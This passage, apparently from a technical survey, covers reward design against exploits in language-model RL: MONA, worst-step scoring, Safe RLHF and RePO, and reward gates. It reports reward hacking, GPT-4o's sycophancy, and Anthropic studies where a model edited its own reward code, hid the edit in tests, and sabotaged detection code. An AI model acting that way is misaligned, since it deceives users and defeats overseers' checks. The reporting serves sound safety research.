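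With noisier approval, an agent with a very short horizon often failed to finish the task. Some intermediate horizon still gave good performance without the exploit, even with a lot of noise. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do anything useful, but it exploited the camera less than with very noisy approval.

The safe range also depends on how many steps the exploit takes. In a version with semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the exploit appeared. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a developer won't normally know how many steps an exploit takes and will have to guess cautiously.

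In a further test, MONA training started from a neural-network policy that always blocked the camera. Training removed this behavior and taught the intended one in about as many steps as training from scratch. This is stronger evidence than a run in which the agent never encounters the exploit, because MONA had to make an established exploit unrewarding.

### Approval based on actual outcomes

Watching how a step turns out may not make an overseer's approval more reliable, because if the outcome reward can be exploited, a good outcome may be the result of an exploit. In the extreme case, the overseer waits for the run to end and sets the approval r_A equal to γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Adding the immediate reward then gives the ordinary return, so MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

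In a less obvious version, a frozen model finishes the task and its score serves as the approval. The agent can't coordinate with its future self, but it can still earn approval by steering the frozen model toward an exploit. In a loan-application task, MONA had stopped a model from basing its decisions on nationality, but the exploit returned when approval came from decisions completed by a frozen model.

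Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| Level | Where the approval comes from | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves steps that would help | The agent can only follow plans that the overseer could carry out |
| 2 | The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does | The agent can only learn steps whose value the overseer can see |
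| 3 | A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the estimate | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from an exploit |
| 4 | The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing an exploit unknowingly |
| 5 | The agent finishes the task in a realistic simulator | Only exploits that the simulator fails to reproduce lose their reward |
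| 6 | The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer adds up the rewards | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect level 2 to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main language-model experiments. It requires less of the overseer than level 1, because judging a plan is usually easier than coming up with it and carrying it out. The order of the levels is supported mostly by argument, since the experiments compared only a few of them.

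More accurate prediction isn't always safer either. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for that reward. In Camera Dropbox, the optimal policy for the measured reward blocks the camera, so an overseer who perfectly predicted measured reward would approve the exploit. The experiment avoided this only because the approval came from the corrected reward.

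### Learned approval

A developer who already had a corrected reward could train on it directly, so a practical version of MONA has to get its approval from somewhere else. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal approval with two learned classifiers. For each step, one classifier estimated the probability that the run would show the intended behavior, and the other estimated the probability that it would show the exploit. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

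The table compares the best run with learned approval to results that the original researchers had released.

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA with ideal approval | MONA with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behavior | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

Learned approval produced no exploits, but the agent also seldom completed the task properly. It could barely push a box, so it had little opportunity to block the camera with one. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training, which lasted 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most settings also had only one random seed. Longer training could produce a competent agent that leaves the camera alone, or one that learns to exploit the classifiers.

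### What MONA costs

MONA earns less measured reward almost by definition, because it doesn't try to maximize the total. Part of what it gives up may be valuable. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that expert players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of that move, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. MONA can still outperform its overseer to some extent. If the approval matches the reward an expert would go on to earn, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert.

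MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit into a single step. If a chatbot's whole response counts as one step, flattering the user or guessing in one word earns its reward immediately, and MONA is no different from ordinary reinforcement learning.

Dividing the work into smaller steps leaves less room for such exploits, but it makes the overseer's job harder, because the overseer has to judge each small step by what it might lead to. The developer has to choose steps short enough that the agent can't do anything unacceptable within one. Farquhar and colleagues write that nobody may know how short that is for a very capable agent.

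In 2025, MONA's designers advised against using it on the systems of the time. They preferred to monitor more closely and correct the reward when someone noticed an exploit. They designed MONA for agents whose exploits people can't reliably detect. It could be useful sooner where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable, because ordinary reinforcement learning against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to avoid detection.

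### When the answer is trusted and the steps are not

In mathematics, the roles are often reversed. A program can check the final answer, so the outcome reward is T. The exploitable scores come from a process reward model, which is trained to judge each step of a solution. MONA would be a poor choice here because it would prevent T, the only trusted reward, from affecting how the early steps are trained.

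Developers add step scores because an answer check can show that a long solution failed, but not where. But the scores can accumulate, as in the earlier example of a model that repeated unnecessary steps. That experiment, from *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small 2024 model. A correct answer earned 5 points, and each step earned a score of at most 1 from the process reward model.

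| Training reward | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90% |
| Answer check alone | 30.58% |
| Answer check and summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Answer check and capped step scores | 30.30% |
| Answer check and differences between step scores | 30.68% |
| Answer check with both remedies | 31.44% |

With summed scores, accuracy fell to less than half its original level after one pass through the data. The model wrote many tiny steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One response had a return of 146.42, about 29 times the reward for a correct answer. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 didn't prevent this.

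The process reward model's training probably contributed. The researchers labeled a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer, so a pointless step that does no harm counts as correct.

When each step's reward is the difference between neighboring scores, only the first step's score remains in the total. A wrong answer can then receive at most 1 point, while a correct one receives at least 5, so giving up a correct answer never increases the total. This satisfies the gap condition from the analysis of bounded rewards, because the answer check provides the gap. The repaired step scores were safe, but even with both remedies they improved accuracy by less than one point over the answer check alone.

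### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, locate the main problem in the addition. As the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, summing lets a few high-scoring steps make up for incorrect ones. Their method, PURE, gives the whole solution the score of its worst step:

min(r₁, r₂, …, r_n).

Suppose a solution has two planning steps that score 0.9 each, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −0.5. If each step receives the undiscounted sum of its own score and all later scores, the three steps receive 1.3, 0.4 and −0.5. Before any baseline is subtracted, training reinforces the planning and discourages the calculation, so the model can learn to plan without ever solving the problem. Under the minimum rule, all three steps receive −0.5, and adding ten more planning steps, also scoring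 0.9, would not change the minimum, although it would raise the sum by 9.

Taking the minimum also keeps the range of E from growing with the length of the solution. The reward still adds the answer check to the step scores, but R is now the range of a single step score.

In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation. It multiplies each score r_i by a weight proportional to e^(−r_i/τ), where τ is a small constant and the weights sum to 1. As τ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score. The training program can then sum the weighted scores as usual, so the rest of the code stays the same.

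Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems and measured its average accuracy on five math benchmarks. In the combined runs, only a tenth of the problems had an answer check.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5% |
| Answer checks alone | 48.3% |
| Summed step scores, with or without answer checks | About 30% |
| Minimum step score alone | 49.3% |
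| Minimum step score and answer checks | 53.3% |

Both runs with summed scores collapsed at step 25, and the table gives their accuracy at step 80. For the other trained models, it gives the accuracy of each run's best checkpoint. The answer checks did not prevent the collapse, but they covered few problems. The 2024 experiment is better evidence that answer checks can fail even when they cover every problem.

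The combined method's lead comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where its accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60.0% for either reward alone. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. However, the combination also beat the better single reward by two to three points on two other models.

The answer checks had a clearer effect on stability. With the minimum step score alone, the model eventually exploited the reward in every run. In the main run this happened at training step 270, when the step scores rose and correctness fell sharply. The model had learned to write an irrelevant phrase such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gave the phrase a high score that couldn't reflect the lack of a solution after it. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

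The minimum doesn't remove every incentive to manipulate the steps. When the researchers calculated advantages by subtracting the average step score of the other responses, solutions with more steps lost more. The model learned to put its whole solution into one step, which left no separate steps to score.

Other methods try to improve the scores themselves. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, which keeps its process reward matched to the policy's current responses, so that the policy has less chance to drift toward text that is scored inaccurately. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a version of the same base model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9%, close to the result for the minimum step score alone.

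A further run, on Qwen2.5-7B, doubled the step scores and kept the answer checks. Training went well until step 361, when long, repetitive responses began to pass the answer check. This check was supposed to be the trusted reward, but it accepted the repetition because it checked only the answer. The process reward model didn't catch the repetition either, because its training data contained nothing like it. Within five updates, both accuracy and reward had collapsed. Detecting repetitive responses and giving them zero reward didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

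## Mixed reward signals in RLHF

For most of what people want from a chatbot, developers combine several learned scores for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and user approval. A model can exploit any of these scores to some degree, so the score developers trust is often just the one that has caused the fewest problems so far.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

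The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings were a sensible signal to try because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

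Here, T was the primary reward and E was the user ratings. Adding a reward can weaken T even if nobody lowers T's weight, because T then makes up a smaller part of the total. T's influence can also weaken gradually. Suppose an honest response scores 0.10 points higher in total reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.04. Any one or two of the changes leave the honest response ahead, but all three put the flattering one ahead by 0.02. This would fit OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

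OpenAI called this diagnosis an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It also said that user memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. In a shorter statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said only that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

Neither statement gives the weights, describes the primary reward or explains how the company turned ratings into a reward. Neither reports a training run that left out only the ratings. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether flattery earned the highest total reward or whether the training algorithm distorted the weights.

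OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the trial. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no evaluation used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. A constraint wouldn't have helped either, because a developer can't set a floor for something nobody measures. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

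The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, block launches over behavior problems even when user trials go well, and give more weight to hands-on testing.

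Most of these measures are meant to catch a bad model before release. For training itself, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction and refine its methods to steer the model away from sycophancy. Flattery probably raises long-term satisfaction less than it raises immediate approval, but a model might still learn to exploit the long-term signal.

### Fixed weights and a learned multiplier

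Academic experiments provide the details that the GPT-4o case lacks, though on much weaker models. An early experiment, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. Harmlessness was T and helpfulness was E. The two conflict when, for example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, because a complete answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer.

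Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each response as safe or unsafe. The crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when asked for a single overall preference. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety rankings and labels.

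The safe and unsafe labels were necessary for setting a limit on cost. Rankings only constrain the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would fit them equally well, and a limit of zero would be meaningless. The labels fix the zero point, so a positive cost means the model predicts harm. The training algorithm could then keep the average cost below a limit by adjusting a Lagrange multiplier.

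Dai and colleagues compared this method with training on a fixed combination, R − νC, where R is the helpfulness score, C is the cost and ν is the weight on cost. They tried seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100, which correspond to values of w from about 0.01 to 0.99. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses with those of the original model.

- At ν = 0.01 and 0.5, training improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness.
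- At ν = 5, 10 and 100, it improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness.
- At ν = 1 and 2, the improvements were more balanced but still smaller than with the learned multiplier.

This is good evidence that a developer can easily choose a bad fixed weight, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight would have worked, because only two of the seven values were in the useful range. In theory, fixed weights and constraints lead to the same Pareto front, so any real advantage probably came from changing the weight during training.

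Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. These improvements did not come from the multiplier alone, because each round also used new human judgments and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training data.

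### Averages that hide unsafe responses

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. They found this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that a model can meet this limit and still give unsafe responses. For example, two responses with costs of −10 and 5 have an average cost of −2.5, but the second is unsafe.

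A very cautious answer to a harmless question can score high enough to offset a dangerous answer elsewhere, a problem called safety compensation. This rewards the model for becoming more cautious where it is already safe. The same problem arises when a model guesses on hard questions and makes up for it on easy ones, but in safety compensation the size of each score matters too.

RePO replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). A safe response and an unsafe one with a cost of 5 then count as 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the safe one no longer offsets the unsafe one. RePO trains the model only for helpfulness on responses below the limit. On unsafe responses, it trains on a combination of helpfulness and cost, with a penalty weight that rises as long as the model produces any unsafe responses.

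This weight never falls. The constrained quantity is an average of nonnegative numbers, so it can never be strictly below the limit of zero. Slater's condition therefore fails, and Peng and colleagues don't call the weight a Lagrange multiplier. They also cap the weight to keep training stable, so a sufficiently helpful unsafe response could still receive a higher reward than a safe one.

They tested the method on Alpaca-7B and on Llama3.2-3B, a newer and smaller model.

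| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Original | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Original | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

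After Safe RLHF, Llama's average cost was well below zero, yet almost a quarter of its responses were unsafe according to the cost model. RePO reduced this share to less than a tenth. It also slightly raised the models' average helpfulness scores, whereas Safe RLHF lowered them.

In another test, Peng and colleagues started from a model that met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit made it no safer, because the model already met that limit. Training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

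GPT-4 rated far fewer responses safe than the cost model did. The two judged largely different prompts, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But the cost model also supplied the training signal, and a model trained to satisfy a judge tends to score well with that judge. RePO prevents one response from compensating for another, but it can't correct a cost model that classifies a harmful response as safe.

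*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee any particular probability that the trained model will meet its limit, and proposes a method that does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor to Safe RLHF, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. This is more relevant to hidden unsafe responses, because two models with the same average cost can produce very different numbers of dangerous responses.

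*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the basic method to models that handle images as well as text, and again adjusts the multiplier using a running average of the cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty, so researchers haven't agreed that the weight has to be learned.

### Holding a reward where it stops being useful

Safe RLHF assumes that one score is reliable enough to limit the other. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for when every reward is exploitable: find the point at which each reward stops tracking quality, and hold the reward there during training.

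GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, was trained with two rewards to write the next line of everyday conversations. One measured how closely the line matched the wording of a real reply, allowing for synonyms. The other measured whether the line had the same intent as the real reply, such as asking a question or giving information. An average of several other automatic measures of vocabulary and diversity stood in for human ratings of true quality.

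They first trained models on each reward separately, with no KL penalty, and measured quality during training. In both cases quality rose and then fell. They call the reward level at which quality peaked the proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best level for each depends on the other. They therefore fitted a smooth surface that predicts quality from both rewards, and used the reward levels at its highest point as targets.

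They then compared several ways of using these targets.

| Method | What training tries to do |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Maximize a weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL penalty |
| Minimums | Stay close to the reference model while each reward is at or above its target |
| Exact targets | Stay close to the reference model while each reward equals its target |
| Maximums | Maximize the weighted sum while each reward is at or below its target |

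With exact targets, the multiplier can become negative. If the target for intent is 0.48 and the model reaches 0.50, training starts to penalize intent until it comes back down. With a minimum, the multiplier can fall only to zero, so the reward may keep rising as a side effect of training on the other one. In the experiment, the intent reward rose past its target this way.

Exact targets gave the best quality at the end of training, slightly ahead of minimums, and both beat fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, because Moskovitz and colleagues chose the fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the targets. Maximums did worse than the other two constrained methods. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, since using maximums pushes each reward up and then penalizes it for getting too high.

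In models trained for three times as long as the runs used to tune the settings, exact targets held up better than fixed weights. This suggests that a weight chosen for one length of training may be wrong for a longer one. With a target, the model gains no reward from improving its exploit beyond the required level.

But the targets have to be accurate. When the researchers set them 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but leveled off lower. When they set them 10% too high, training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, and quality suffered. Targets found for each reward separately also worked less well than targets found jointly.

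Finding the targets requires some access to true quality and many trial runs. Moskovitz and colleagues replaced the trial runs with a search that adjusts the targets during a single run, checking quality after the model reaches each new pair. The search did well, though it sometimes settled on targets that were only locally best. They caution that the range of possible targets was small, so the search may have started near a good pair.

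The targets are also averages, as in Safe RLHF, so a policy can meet them even if a few of its responses heavily exploit the reward. The usual guarantee for multipliers covers only the average of the policies from training, not the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem for RLHF with several constraints.

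*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the method with an LLM-based reward model. It estimates the proxy point several times against a stronger "gold" model and uses the most conservative estimate. This makes sense when setting the target too high does more harm than setting it too low, but it still requires a better judge than the reward model, at least for a while.

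### Using the exploitable reward only at the end

A simpler way to limit an exploitable reward is to use it only briefly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained this way. For mathematics, code and logic, its developers checked answers with rules instead of learned reward models, because they had seen models exploit learned reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning.

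Rules can't judge whether a response to an ordinary request is helpful, so the developers used learned reward models for those requests. The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and they added the general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400. They report that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking.

This schedule doesn't change which behavior earns the most reward. If the exploit scores highest, it still does in the last 400 steps, so the developers are relying on training to end before the model learns it. The KL penalty probably added little protection, because its coefficient was only 0.001 in the first stage and the second stage kept most of the same settings.

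The right number of steps also depends on the model, the learning rate and the reward model, so 400 steps may be too many in other setups. Wang and colleagues describe methods that look for warning signs during training and stop before quality collapses. These methods adapt better than a fixed schedule, but they work only if the signs appear before the collapse.

### Mixing rewards and mixing prompts

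DeepSeek's second-stage reward is a sum of three terms, for reasoning, general requests and language, but only the language term applies to every response. It is the share of words in the intended language. A response to a mathematics problem also gets the rule-based reward, while a response to a general request gets either the helpfulness reward or the safety reward, depending on which dataset the request came from.

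Adding a trusted reward (T) to an exploitable one (E) can protect behavior when both score the same response, because an exploit lowers T and that loss can outweigh the gain in E. If T and E score different prompts, an exploit on an E prompt doesn't reduce T, because T isn't measured there.

Suppose an honest response earns a trusted reward T = 1 and an exploitable reward E = 0.2, while an exploit earns T = 0 and E = 1. One developer rewards every response with 0.6T + 0.4E. Another uses only T on 60% of prompts and only E on the other 40%. The table gives the average reward for three policies.

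| Policy | Both rewards on every response | Different rewards on different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Always exploits | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Honest on the 60%, exploits on the 40% | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Always being honest is the best policy for the first developer, but under the second developer's setup, the best policy is to be honest only on prompts where honesty earns the most reward. Using more T prompts doesn't change this. If T provides the reward on 99% of prompts, a policy that is always honest averages 0.992, while the split policy still averages 1.00. Raising the reward on the T prompts doesn't help either, and GRPO would cancel the increase because it rescales rewards separately for each prompt.

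Mixing the two kinds of prompts can still help if the model can't tell them apart, or if habits learned on one kind carry over to the other. The protection then depends on how the model generalizes, which the reward doesn't control.

A reward can also cover only part of a response. DeepSeek applied its helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but applied its safety reward to both the reasoning and the summary.

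### Ordinary good-behavior training alongside gameable tasks

Two studies at Anthropic tested whether ordinary training in good behavior keeps a model from getting worse on tasks it can game. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid et al., 2024) used a series of tasks that a model could exploit in increasingly serious ways. The first tasks rewarded the model for agreeing with users' political views. In a later one, it could edit a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward.

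The model did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also changed the tests to hide the edit. A model without the earlier training never did it in 100,000 trials. Although the rate was very low, the behavior had spread from milder exploits to one that the researchers had never rewarded.

Denison and colleagues also added a reward for helpful, honest and harmless behavior to the gameable tasks and mixed in ordinary chat prompts, but this didn't prevent the tampering. Training the model to stop the early sycophancy reduced tampering but didn't eliminate it. The tasks were artificial and deliberately easy to game, so the study shows that gaming can spread from sycophancy to tampering, but not that this is common.

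In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues used more realistic tasks in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its models. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in other ways. For example, when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

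Safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks. This resembles the split policy in the table, which behaves well only where training rewards it. Chat training put little pressure on the model to change its behavior in agentic tasks, so the split may not have been deliberate.

More varied safety training worked better, as the example would suggest, because it left fewer kinds of situation in which good behavior went unrewarded. Preventing the cheating also worked. More surprisingly, so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks. It still cheated, but the misbehavior mostly stopped spreading to other situations. The researchers think this is because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being badly behaved in general.

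## Gates, minimum rules and strict priority

Training good behavior on other tasks leaves the reward for an exploit in place. A more direct remedy is to change how the trusted reward T and the exploitable reward E combine, so that a gain in E can't make up for a loss in T on the same response.

### The trust-anchored gate

Li and colleagues replace the weighted sum with

T(1 + λE)/(1 + λ),

where λ is a positive number that sets how much E matters. This is a gate, because a response with T = 0 earns nothing however much E it has. If both rewards are either 0 or 1, the payoffs differ from those of an equal sum in only one place.

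| Rule | Neither | E only | T only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gate, λ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A short wrong answer now gets no more reward than a long wrong one. In a group of eight wrong answers, every reward is 0, so GRPO has no difference to magnify.

Li and colleagues prove that the gate reverses their result for equal sums. In their model with three options, b is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and ρ is the chance that working succeeds otherwise. If b is below 1 and ρ is above 0, GRPO drives the probability of working to 1 for any positive λ and any starting policy that gives each option nonzero probability. The proof again compares guessing and working under the same random draws. With probability b, both earn 1. Otherwise, guessing earns 0, while working earns 1/(1 + λ) with probability ρ. Working therefore never earns less than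 guessing, and on average it earns (1 − b)ρ/(1 + λ) more.

With b = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the gate raised working to 99% of responses in 395 updates. The equal sum led to guessing from the same starting point. Learning can be far slower when working rarely has an advantage. With b = 0.95 and ρ = 0.1, it took 1.2 million updates in one calculation.

The model assumes that guessing and working are equally likely to earn both rewards. Without that assumption, the less accurate behavior can score higher, even though the gate withholds E from wrong answers, because it may earn E more often when it is correct. At λ = 1, for example, a policy that is always correct but never short averages 0.5, while one that is correct 60% of the time and always short averages 0.6.

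The exchange bound limits this trade too. Let B be the average of T × E. When both rewards are 0 or 1, B is the share of responses that earn both. The policy π with the highest gated reward loses at most λ points of T for each point of B it gains. Since B can't exceed T when E is at most 1, π also keeps at least 1/(1 + λ) of the highest possible T, which is half at λ = 1 and 91% at λ = 0.1. If E can reach R instead of 1, the guaranteed share falls to 1/(1 + λR), so a developer still has to cap E.

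Li and colleagues tested the gate with λ = 1 on the tasks where equal sums had failed. The table gives pass@4.

| Second reward | 1.7B, correctness alone | 1.7B, gate | 4B, correctness alone | 4B, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.481 | 0.453 | 0.634 | 0.581 |
| Negative answer | 0.481 | 0.494 | 0.634 | 0.632 |
| Program under 60 ms | 0.325 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.595 |
| Program under 3 ms | 0.325 | 0.335 | 0.593 | 0.585 |

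When the gated reward included brevity, the 4B model's responses averaged 175 tokens, 44% fewer than after training on correctness alone. The share of single answers that were correct fell from 50.3% to 43.8%, but the share that were both correct and short rose from 11.8% to 33.2%. The average gated reward therefore rose from 0.31 to 0.385, so the gate allows a model to trade accuracy for brevity.

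The gate also doesn't discourage short wrong answers. They made up 38.6% of the 1.7B model's responses, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. Presumably the model learned brevity from its correct answers and applied it to problems it couldn't solve briefly. Accuracy was between 25.4% and 28.2% for values of λ from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31.0% for correctness alone.

Rewarding brevity reduced accuracy most on Llama-3.1-8B. With the gate, the model got 62.7% of answers right, barely more than with the equal sum. It got 76.6% right when correctness was the only reward.

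### Choosing the trusted reward by drift

Li and colleagues propose a test for developers who aren't sure which reward to treat as T. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the reference model, and trust the reward whose copy moved least. They reason that the reference model almost never produces an exploit, so learning one requires a large move.

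They measure the KL divergence per token on responses the trained copy writes. Suppose training raises the probability of a response from one in a billion to 5%. The divergence is about 0.84 nats when measured on the trained copy's responses, but only about 0.05 nats when measured on the reference model's responses, because the reference model hardly ever writes that response.

The test picked correctness as the reward to trust for both Qwen models, whichever of the four second rewards it was paired with. Copies trained on the other rewards moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as copies trained on correctness. When the researchers measured the divergence on the reference model's responses instead, brevity moved the 4B model less than correctness did, so the test would have picked brevity.

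Low drift is evidence about a reward, but it doesn't prove that the reward is sound, because an exploit can be something the reference model already does often. If the model flatters users half the time, learning to flatter them every time takes only 0.69 nats (ln 2) of drift. A model that solves 5% of problems would need about 3 nats to solve them all, so for responses of similar length the test would rate the reward for flattery as more trustworthy. A broken grader that gives every response full marks would do even better, since every GRPO advantage would be zero and the model wouldn't move.

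The result also depends on dividing by length. On the 4B model, the divergence was 4.18 nats per token for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. If the brevity copy writes nine tokens per response and the correctness copy writes 300, the totals are about 38 and 303 nats, which reverses the ranking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee that a reward matches the developer's true goal.

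### The minimum rule and joint success

A stricter rule pays the lower of the two rewards, min(T, E).

| Rule | Neither | E only | T only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Like the gate, this rule gives no reward for a short wrong answer, but it collapsed in most of the same tests. With the brevity reward, pass@4 was 0.142 on the 1.7B model and 0.219 on the 4B model, and both models wrote answers of about nine tokens.

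The minimum rule probably failed because it also gives no reward for a correct long answer. Before training, the 4B model solved about 5% of the problems, but only 0.3% of its answers were both correct and short. A group of eight answers therefore contained a correct one about a third of the time and a correct short one about 2% of the time. The gate lets the model learn to solve problems first and shorten its solutions later, while the minimum rule lets it learn only from the rare correct short answers, many of which are probably lucky guesses. Reinforcing those answers produces more guesses, about a fifth of which are right. With the gate, the same model gave correct short answers 33.2% of the time, so the minimum rule did worse even on the outcome it rewards.

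The negative-answer reward made joint success impossible on about 95% of the problems. The 4B model lost no reward on those problems by giving a negative answer, and its pass@4 fell to 0.051. The 1.7B model didn't collapse, but its pass@4 stalled at 0.387. A very large λ would create the same difficulty for the gate, because the reward for T alone is 1/(1 + λ).

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, used a joint-success reward to train models to solve mathematics problems in several languages. A response earned 1 only if it was correct, followed the required format and stayed in the language of the question. They note that successes become extremely scarce under such strict objectives when the model reasons poorly in a language. They therefore put the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt and gradually shortened this hint to nothing. When the hints stayed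 throughout training, the model earned more reward but did worse without them.

On a multilingual benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained this way gave a correct answer in the right language 28.6% of the time. GRPO with an added language reward reached 26.3%. GRPO with only accuracy and format rewards reached 3.3%, because the model drifted into English.

### Conditional rewards and thresholds

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps T as a separate reward and sets E to zero unless T reaches a threshold t. With equal weights, a response earns T + E if T ≥ t, and T alone otherwise.

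| Rule | Neither | E only | T only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional reward, t = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

These payoffs are twice those of the gate at λ = 1. GRPO cancels constant factors, so the two rules give the same training under it when both rewards are 0 or 1. GDPO normalizes T and the conditional E separately, which can change their relative influence.

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on an ordinary length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, but lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows the results on AIME, a set of hard competition problems.

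| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
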